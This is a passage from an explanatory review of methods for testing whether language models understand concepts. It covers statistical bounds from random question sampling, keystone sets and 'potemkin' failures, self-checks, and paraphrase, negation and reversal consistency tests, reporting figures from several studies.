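r = 1 − δ^(1/n)

A clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. When n is large, the bound is very close to ln(1/δ)/n, which is about 3/n for δ = 0.05.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a more general bound that also covers runs with some failures. If x is the share of ridiculous answers in the sample, the upper bound on the true rate is the largest y for which

x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

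When x is 0, the left side becomes ln(1/(1 − y)), and solving for y gives 1 − δ^(1/n) again. The table shows the bounds at 95% confidence.

| Questions asked | Highest plausible rate after no ridiculous answers | Highest plausible rate after three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

So a model that gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 questions could still be giving them 0.3% of the time, nearly six times the limit of 0.05%. It would have to get through about 5,840 questions without a ridiculous answer to show that it meets the limit. If it gave three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions wouldn't be enough.

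Showing that a model fails can take fewer questions. If 1% of its answers are ridiculous, 1,000 questions are enough to conclude that it exceeds the limit. Estimating the average score also takes fewer questions. A model that averages 0.9 on 100 questions clearly passes if the passing grade is below 0.81 and clearly fails if the grade is above 0.96, but the tester can't conclude either way for grades in between. With 10,000 questions, that range narrows to 0.892 to 0.908. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, as a rule of thumb, 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. They estimate that human grading costs $5 to $50 an answer. At $10, grading 10,000 answers would cost $100,000, and the tester would have to pay again after every retraining.

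The bounds hold however large the scope is and however the model works, as long as the tester draws the questions independently. But they apply to the scope as a whole. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has failing kidneys, and that a model gives all of these patients a dangerous dose but treats everyone else correctly. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with failing kidneys, in which case the model would make no errors on the test. A clinic that cares about these patients should sample them separately, since 1,000 correct answers about them would bound their failure rate at 0.3%.

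Question writers may also leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention this worry but aren't sure how serious it is, since a model that lacked such basic knowledge would probably fail harder questions too.

They concluded in 2024 that language models could pass their test in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but didn't understand any nontrivial subject. They supported this with a ChatGPT conversation from November 2023 and didn't report a full run of the test, so their conclusion is informal and old.

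### Letting an explanation stand for many answers

Teachers often ask students to explain their answers, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out how much this could save. Suppose a model explains an answer by giving a procedure, and the procedure gives good answers to a share p of all the questions in the scope. The tester can then stop sampling those questions and spend her whole budget on the others. If she asks n of the others and gets no ridiculous answers, the bound for the whole scope becomes

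(1 − p) × (1 − δ^(1/n))

In their example, half the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature. Once the model has given a correct method for multiplication, 1,000 answers about literature, none of them ridiculous, bound the overall rate of ridiculous answers at 0.15% instead of 0.3%. This advantage grows quickly with p, the share of questions the method covers. If 90% of a clinic's questions are about the dose at a given clearance, and the model states the rule of 2 mg for each mL/min, then 1,000 acceptable answers to the remaining questions give the same bound as 10,000 acceptable answers to random questions.

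Only a definite procedure counts, such as a computer program, an equation or a lookup table. In the 2023 conversation, the user described three events, A, B and C. B happened during A, while C started after A started and ended before B ended. The user asked whether B or C started first, which can't be determined from this information. ChatGPT gave one order, then the other when the user questioned it, with a plausible explanation each time. A tester could have learned nothing from either explanation about how ChatGPT would answer similar questions.

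The calculation also assumes that the model used the procedure it gave and would use it for every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the second assumption is especially optimistic. A model could state the dosing rule correctly but still recall 200 mg from a textbook whenever a patient's notes looked ordinary. Other methods are needed to find out whether a stated procedure matches what happens inside the model. But a clinic can often avoid the problem by running the procedure itself. If the model writes the dosing rule as a short program, a pharmacist can check the program and use it for every patient.

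### Keystone sets

A teacher might ask three questions rather than 1,000. If those three were a random sample, answering all of them correctly would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. A short exam can work only if the teacher already knows a lot about how students go wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. Let X be the set of all statements relevant to a concept. An interpretation f marks each statement in X as valid or invalid, and one interpretation, f*, is correct. Of all the possible interpretations, people hold only some, which make up the set F_h. A keystone set S is a minimal set of statements for which the following is true:

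if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, a person who gets every item in S right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose every nurse chooses the dose in one of three ways. Some know the rule, some give everyone 200 mg, and some give 200 mg but halve it for anyone with a clearance below 60 mL/min. At a clearance of 75, the correct dose is 150 mg, and only those who know the rule will give it. The question about 75 is therefore a keystone set on its own. A question about 100 would be useless because all the nurses would get it right, and a question about 50 would catch only those who give everyone 200 mg.

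Someone who worked out the dose by adding 75 to the clearance would get 150 mg at a clearance of 75, which is right, but 175 mg at 100, which is wrong. Nurses are unlikely to do this, so the question about 75 is still a good test for them, but it would be a bad test for models if a model could do it.

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations that models can have, and show that keystone sets for people are valid for models if F_l = F_h. It would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to also be in F_h. They use the term potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, for a model that passes a keystone set but still has the wrong interpretation. Each question that the model then gets wrong is a potemkin.

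The definition of a keystone set is clear, but applying it requires knowing F_h, and nobody has a full list of the ways people misunderstand even a haiku. The study's keystone set is mostly a single question that asks for a definition of the concept, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Critics have objected that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, which seems right. Strevens imagines a biology student who knows all the formulas for effective population but has no idea what they are for. If people can pass by memorising, a definition isn't a keystone set even for people, and a model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it may be failing as people do.

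### What happened when models used the concepts

The study covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each concept, graded the 224 definitions themselves, and accepted 94.2% of them. They then tested how well each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

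In the classification task, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. For each literary and game theory concept, it saw five true examples and five false ones. For the biases, it read 40 posts by Reddit users asking whether they were overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists. In the generation task, the model had to produce an example that met constraints such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to turn something into an example or a non-example, for instance by filling in the missing part of a poem to make it a haiku.

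The best-known failure involves an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The published rates are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. However, the researchers doubled the error rate for classification, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time and they wanted guessing to correspond to a rate of 1. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. Some readers have halved all three rates, but the researchers didn't double the other two.

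The next table gives the actual percentages, with the doubling removed. The last two columns come from tests in which the models checked their own work.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example | Disagreed in the automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% | 18% |
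| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

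These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have long since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

The rates also varied widely by subject. Averaged across the seven models, about 71% of the generated game theory examples were wrong, compared with 40% of the literary ones and 16% of those about biases. Some of the game theory prompts required every number in the payoff table to be different. A model could therefore construct a valid Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and fail only because it broke this instruction by using the number 3 twice.

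The biases were the hardest subject for classification, with the models disagreeing with the psychologists on about a third of the judgements. But it is hard to tell from one post whether a Reddit user is showing "naive cynicism", and psychologists could easily disagree with each other about it.

Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They argue on qualitative grounds that people wouldn't, and give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they picked these examples to illustrate the point and didn't test a comparison group of people.

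Some of the items look hard for anyone, including people who know the concept being tested. One item on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* page concerns the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because you made it yourself. A woman writes that she baked a tres leches cake and her husband hasn't tried it. The model has to write one line she could have added that would make it obvious that the IKEA effect is not present. A good answer might have had her say that the cake wasn't very good. GPT-4o instead wrote a complaint that the husband doesn't value the things she puts time into, and none of the recorded answers counted as correct.

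Some of the grades may also be wrong. In another item, John and Alexa are going on a date and each can dress up or dress down. The model has to change the payoffs to make the game symmetric, so that each player's payoff depends on the choices and not on who makes them. Gemini-2.0 gave both players +2 if they both dress up, +5 if they both dress down and −10 if they choose differently. That game is symmetric, but Stanford AIMS Lab lists the answer as incorrect. We can't tell from one item how common such errors are, but it is a reason to check a sample of the grades before relying on the percentages.

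### Slips and larger keystone sets

Under the formal definition, a model that marks even one statement wrongly has the wrong interpretation, because f then differs from f*. By the same standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a line wouldn't understand haikus. Leyton-Brown and Shoham avoid this problem by allowing some wrong answers and a tiny share of ridiculous ones.

The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, although many models generate words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. A single wrong answer can't establish a potemkin in the strict sense, which would be a lasting misunderstanding.

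Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that one definition is too little evidence. In a simulation, they counted a model as passing the keystone set only if it both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it answered ten more classification questions correctly, excluding models that did no better than chance. Enlarging the keystone set brought only modest gains.

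They take this as a reply to the objection, but slips could produce much the same result. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get ten questions in a row right only 35% of the time, and one that is right 72.5% of the time would do so 4% of the time. With such errors, adding questions to the keystone set wouldn't help, because getting one question right would be no evidence about the next. If instead a model understood some concepts and badly misunderstood others, the extra questions should have weeded out the ones it misunderstood, and the gains should have been larger. So the result suggests that the failures were spread fairly widely across concepts. That makes it hard to certify a model with a few questions, but it doesn't show that the model had a strange, fixed idea of what a haiku is.

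### Asking models to check their own work

A model could fail these tasks because it has a coherent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it applies the concept differently on different occasions. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a new query, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether they were examples of the concept. A model with a coherent mistake should classify its answers the same way it did when producing them, just as someone with the wrong syllable count for haikus would judge her own poems to be haikus.

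The models gave inconsistent answers 11% of the time, which the study doubles to give an incoherence score of 0.22. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time and o3-mini 1.5%. On game theory, Claude-3.5's rate was 52%, about what chance would produce. The three models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were all below the average. Mancoridis and Hitzig later ran similar checks on ten models, most of them newer, and again found large differences.

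The low scores may be somewhat better than they should be, because the text given back to the model sometimes includes the answer. In one item from Stanford AIMS Lab, o3-mini describes a game, explains why it isn't a case of strict dominance and calls it a "non-example". To agree with itself, o3-mini only has to read its own conclusion. This makes some of the failures more surprising. GPT-4o wrote a game in which no strategy could be eliminated, correctly explained that this made it a non-example of iterated dominance, and then classified it incorrectly.

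The automated test applies the same idea to any subject. The researchers start with a question from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades the answers in separate queries. It should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones, and each failure to do so counts as a potemkin.

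Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.62 and describe it as a lower bound on the true rate. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either answering or grading, and that the test misses failures when the model accepts a wrong answer.

But they measured a rate of 0.31 and doubled it to correct for chance. The argument is about counting failures, and 31% of the grades were wrong. The doubled figure describes how close the grading came to guesswork, so the argument doesn't show that at least 62% of anything was wrong.

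Even 31% is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. Half the test depends on the model inserting a subtle error, but it might insert something that isn't an error, or the grader might miss a slip that a knowledgeable person could also miss. If half the answers were altered, a grader that accepted everything would be wrong about only that half. Its actual rate would be 50% and its published rate 1, however well it understood the subject. Gemini-2.0, at 43%, isn't far from that 50%.

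The two self-checks also rank the models very differently. Gemini-2.0 and o3-mini rarely disagreed with their own examples but did badly in the automated test, while Claude-3.5 did the reverse. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect their rankings to be more similar. The incoherence results are probably the stronger evidence, because that test uses a simpler task and doesn't depend on planting errors.

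### A similar test on newer models

The closest thing to a rerun on 2026 models is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which adapts the tests to use puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of haikus and biases. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The five models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

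For each of 400 puzzles, the model had to define the rule by writing a program that carries it out. It also had to judge whether five new pairs followed the rule, produce a pair of its own, repair a broken pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. A program is a much better definition here than a sentence because the researchers can run it on hundreds of grids, so someone who had only memorised a form of words would not pass.

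The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were unrelated. Every model passed all five more often than this kind of calculation predicts, because a model that passes one test on a puzzle is more likely to pass the others.

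The more useful cases are those in which a model had written a program that solved all the puzzle's own examples. By Beger and colleagues' counts, the models in these cases still misjudged about 7% of the new pairs, produced a faulty pair of their own 16% of the time and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%, though these come from only about 130 successful programs. The second set is probably a better guide to unfamiliar problems, because at least some of the models had trained on the older puzzles.

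Beger and colleagues put more weight on how often a model's program agreed with its answer on another test. When the program was right and the answer was wrong, they agreed only 21.1% of the time, which Beger and colleagues describe as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But low agreement was to be expected, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The frequency of the wrong answers is better evidence, and it is high enough to show that potemkins persisted after the models of 2024.

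Many of these failures look like slips. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. The researchers also retested it ten times, with new examples, on each of 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once on 15 of them, although on average it passed all five tests 70% of the time. The sampling formula would lead us to expect this, since one success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, and ten in a row with a rate as high as 26%.

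A tester with a limited budget can repeat one kind of question or try several. Giving GPT-5.4 five different tests on the same 20 puzzles exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for one test repeated five times. Without the test in which the model produced its own pairs, the rates were almost equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. On this evidence, varying the tests may help, but it doesn't replace a large sample.

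These results have some of the same weaknesses as the earlier study. The examples in a puzzle may fit more than one rule, so a pair that counts as wrong might follow a different, equally reasonable rule. The check on human difficulty was again informal. A new puzzle stayed in if at least one team member other than its author could solve it. The models also mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and reasoning can affect scores a good deal. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 38% of the older puzzles when it could reason first and 22% when it couldn't.

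The results also show the risk of letting an explanation stand for many answers. Beger and colleagues ran each test in a new conversation, so a model that had written a correct program had to work out the rule again before it judged the new pairs, and it sometimes got them wrong. Similarly, a model that gave a clinic the right dosing rule on Monday could get a patient's dose wrong in a new conversation on Tuesday. If even a small part of a 7% error rate were dangerous doses, the model would far exceed a limit of 0.05%. The clinic should therefore keep testing the model on a sample of the questions that the rule covers, unless it uses the rule to calculate doses without the model.

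## Measuring whether answers agree with one another

In a large random test, someone who knows the right doses has to mark every answer. Comparing a model's answers with one another takes people much less work, because a computer can usually do it. It also works when nobody knows the right answer yet, as with forecasts.

### Relations a tester can check

| Relation | First question | Second question | Constraint on the answers |
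|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What daily dose does a patient with a clearance of 50 mL/min need? | A patient's kidneys clear 50 mL of plasma a minute. How much of the drug should she take each day? | They must be the same |
| Negation | Is 100 mg the right dose at a clearance of 50? | Is 100 mg the wrong dose at a clearance of 50? | One must be yes and the other no |
| Converse | What is the right dose at a clearance of 60? | At what clearance is that the right dose? | The second answer must be 60 |
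| Entailment | Do all patients with a clearance below 60 need less than 120 mg? | Does a patient with a clearance of 40 need less than 120 mg? | Yes to the first requires yes to the second |
| Direction of change | What is the dose at a clearance of 80? | What is the dose at a clearance of 40? | The second dose must be lower |
| Probability | How likely is this patient's clearance to fall below 50 within a year? | How likely is it to stay at 50 or above all year? | The two probabilities must sum to one |

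A tester can check all of these without knowing any correct dose, but she often needs to know something else about the drug. To use the converse question, she has to know that no two clearances share a dose, because otherwise the question could have more than one answer. To check the direction of change, she has to know that patients with weaker kidneys need less of the drug.

The relations also catch different mistakes. The model with only the textbook figure always passes the rewording check but fails the converse check. It gives 200 mg as the dose at a clearance of 60, then gives 100 as the clearance for a dose of 200 mg.

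### What disagreement proves

Suppose a tester asks N pairs of equivalent questions, and the model's answers disagree in a share d of the pairs. Two incompatible answers can't both be right, so each of those dN pairs contains at least one error. The model gave 2N answers in all, so

mean error rate ≥ dN / 2N = d/2

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) build their method on this argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They want to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't grade because the systems are better at the task. They point out that the check doesn't show which answer is wrong.

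Agreement offers no matching guarantee. For yes/no questions, we can write the error rate exactly. If w is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, then

mean error rate = d/2 + w

The tester can measure d, but she can't see w, because two wrong answers to equivalent yes/no questions always agree.

If a model answers each of two equivalent yes/no questions with 90% accuracy and its errors are independent, both answers are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. From the 18% disagreement rate, a tester can prove an error rate of at least 9%, close to the true 10%. But if the model always gets both questions wrong together, its answers agree 100% of the time at the same accuracy, and the tester can't prove from agreement alone that it makes any errors.

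The model that uses 3 mg for each mL/min is the extreme case because it passes every check on doses in the table. More of these checks wouldn't expose its error, but comparing a dose with the drug's label would. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only where we have reason to think the model's errors wouldn't coincide.

### Correcting for chance

Answers can also agree because there are few to choose from. Someone who tosses a coin for each of two yes/no questions will agree with herself half the time. The usual correction is

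(C − p) / (1 − p)

where C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate expected by chance. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The potemkin study's doubling of error rates is the same correction with p = 0.5, expressed as a rate of failure.

The tester estimates p from how often the model gives each answer. If the model with independent errors says yes half the time, p is 0.5 and its 82% agreement becomes (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. If yes is instead the correct answer to 90% of the questions, the model says yes 82% of the time, and two unrelated answers would match about 70% of the time. Its corrected score is then only about 0.39, although its accuracy and raw agreement are the same.

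For a model that answers yes to every question, C and p are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. That seems right, since the agreement among its answers carries no information. The correction doesn't help with the 3 mg model, whose answers vary with the clearance just as correct answers would.

Equal average scores don't show that a model's answers agree either, as with the model that scored 60% in each of two languages. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven mostly small, older models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types of causal claim. One, Pythia-12B, was right on 23.1% of both the original sentences and the paraphrases, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

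### The same fact in other words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test of consistency across paraphrases in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word, on 328 sentence patterns they wrote or collected. The patterns covered 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. A model might have to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", choosing from a list of networks.

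The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It correctly gave Amsterdam as the place where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw "was born", but gave Madagascar as the place he "is native to". A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

BERT-large's answers disagreed on 38.9% of pairs, so at least 19% of its answers were wrong. Its answers to the standard wording of each fact were wrong 51.9% of the time, so the disagreement bound accounted for well under half of the errors.

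Consistency was associated with knowledge. Where at least one wording had produced the right answer, BERT-large gave the same answer to both wordings in 65.2% of pairs, compared with 48.1% where none had. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

### The same fact in reverse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model trained on a fact stated in one order can answer questions that reverse it. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", so that no model could already have read about them. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 wordings of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but described the person from the name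 0.1% of the time.

Facts that the model had learned with the name first gave a similar result, with 50.0% correct in the trained direction and none in reverse. In reverse, the model also gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model predicts after A without necessarily changing what it predicts after B.

Their test on real people is less direct, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity's name only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama models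 without such training showed the same pattern.

Language models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a fact this way and asked for its reverse, models of every size were right between 96.67% and 100% of the time. The test was easy, since the models could copy the answer from the prompt, but it shows that they could handle the reversal. The reversal curse, which many people took to mean that models don't grasp this implication, is instead a failure to retrieve a stored fact in the reverse direction. A clinic can largely avoid the problem by putting the drug's label in the prompt, provided that someone knows which label to include.

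Some of these failures aren't contradictions. The prompt for the celebrity questions allowed GPT-4 to answer "I don't know", and giving that answer when asked about the son doesn't contradict naming the mother. Testers should count such answers separately, because the disagreement bound applies only to answers that can't both be right.

The curse also depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' results on reversal tasks. People also find backward recall harder, for example when reciting the alphabet, though Berglund and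 colleagues know of no human effect as stark as this.

### From a person to a dentist

Porada's 2025 thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes a test of whether models apply what they know about a category to its members. For example, a model might accept that a person breathes but deny that a dentist does. The experiments used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and Porada first published them in 2021.

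Porada had the model score the plausibility of short events, replacing the nouns with wider and wider categories. As a category widens, plausibility should usually rise or fall steadily, with at most one peak. For example, "bird flies" is more plausible than either "penguin flies" or "animal flies". But the model's scores jumped up and down. In about half of the cases, the score for a category was higher or lower than the scores for both the next narrower and the next wider category.

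The constraint has exceptions, because what is plausible of a category isn't always plausible of its members. The dentist example works because all living people breathe. But Porada notes that a person can plausibly give birth, while a man can't. A tester who assumed that every patient follows the dosing rule might also wrongly mark down a model for making an exception for patients whose blood is cleaned by a dialysis machine.

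### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues applied their checks to a chess program, Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the rating. When the researchers did this to 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

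These positions are rare in expert play. On 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping the two sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 only 0.4% of the time. Some errors were still severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. A contradiction like this proves that at least one of the ratings was wrong, but the program can still be very strong overall.

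Such errors also become harder to find as a system improves. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

To test forecasting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events years away. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its negation, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9%. The improvement was much smaller for Bayes' rule, where GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 68.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 58.8%. Bayes' rule requires the probability of two events both happening to be the same whichever order one calculates it in.

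Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record and asked again. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They suggest that it was more consistent here because each case had only a few features, so it could decide using a simple rule. A judge who applied a simple but unjust rule would also pass this check.

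### Consistency and later accuracy

Forecasts eventually come true or don't, so researchers can test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asking models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini about events after their training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

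They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could make by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a patient's clearance will fall below 50 and 0.6 that it won't. If it pays those prices for two tickets, each worth $1 if its event happens, it spends $1.10 and is certain to get back $1. Paleka and colleagues use a more refined betting market in which the guaranteed profit, for an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, is

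V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, V is about 0.01, the paper's threshold for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is also off from one by 0.1, but V is about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense, because the second pair implies that the chance of the event not happening is both 1% and 11%. At the 0.01 threshold, o1-mini violated the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

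Across forecasters, total inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the question set and the measure. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, correlated with the Brier score less, at 0.38 and 0.55. So for these models, consistency was a better guide to forecasting accuracy than MMLU performance. But the researchers tested only a small group of forecasters, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is also between forecasters, so a user can't rely on it to decide which of one model's forecasts to trust.

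The correlation with the Brier score varied widely across the ten checks. On questions from news articles, it was −0.36 for the negation check on the betting measure, meaning that more consistent forecasters did somewhat worse. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation check and several others. By their definitions, that forecaster would pass seven of the ten. One check it would fail is the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it would fail had the highest correlations on the betting measure, from 0.63 to 0.75. With so few forecasters this could be luck, but it makes sense to prefer checks that a forecaster can't pass by always saying 50%.

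### Tests on newer models

Models of 2026 handle simple rewording well but still have trouble with negation. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a basic question and four logical variants. For example, they turned "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" into its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly. GPT-5.4 got every question right in 86.6% of families, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 60.3%.

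Gu and Chen call this family consistency, but it measures accuracy as well as agreement. A model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would count as inconsistent. Some of the drop also comes from requiring all five answers to be correct, since a model that independently got each question right 98.9% of the time would get all five right in 94.6% of families. The rest comes mainly from particular kinds of question. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the basic question and its variant correctly 98.7% of the time when the variant was a passive rewording, but 72.4% of the time when it was a contrapositive.

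GPT-5.4 completed 86.6% of families with or without written reasoning, but reasoning changed which questions it got wrong. With reasoning at a high setting, it completed 94% of the families about nested negation, up from 50%. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%, because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times and was wrong every time. OpenAI's older o4-mini completed 96.9% overall, so newer models didn't always do better.

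*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses questions with open answers. In the drug case, a tester might ask which organ removes the drug, then which organ does not. The eight models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were among those that often repeated their original answer. An organ either removes the drug or doesn't, so when a model gives the same answer to both questions, exactly one of them is wrong. The mean error rate on these pairs is therefore at least about 19% for the model that changed its answer most often and 36% for the model that changed it least often.

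*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". Someone testing a medical model should therefore ask it both whether a dose is "unsafe" and whether it is "not safe".

### Random variation and shared errors

If a model gives conflicting answers to two paraphrases of a question, at least one answer is wrong, but the wording may not be the cause, because many models choose words partly at random. A tester can check this by repeating the identical question and measuring how much more often the answers disagree when the wording changes. When Fluri and colleagues did this for their forecasting paraphrases, random variation explained less than 20% of the strong violations.

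People also improve a model's answers by asking the same question several times and taking the most common reply. This works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent errors" for cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in all 15 random samples.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether written reasoning makes such coincidences more common. Two sizes of the Qwen3 model can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself. Each answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers to the same problem would match. If a model gave five wrong doses for one patient, three of them 200 mg and two 120 mg, the chance would be

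(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4

With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. A consistency check can't detect errors that match. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

Answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the subject. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%. Part of the original agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where its answers agreed more than 80% of the time, though Althoubi warns that this figure comes from students' separate runs with no record of the model versions.

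### Faulty paraphrases and a tendency to say yes

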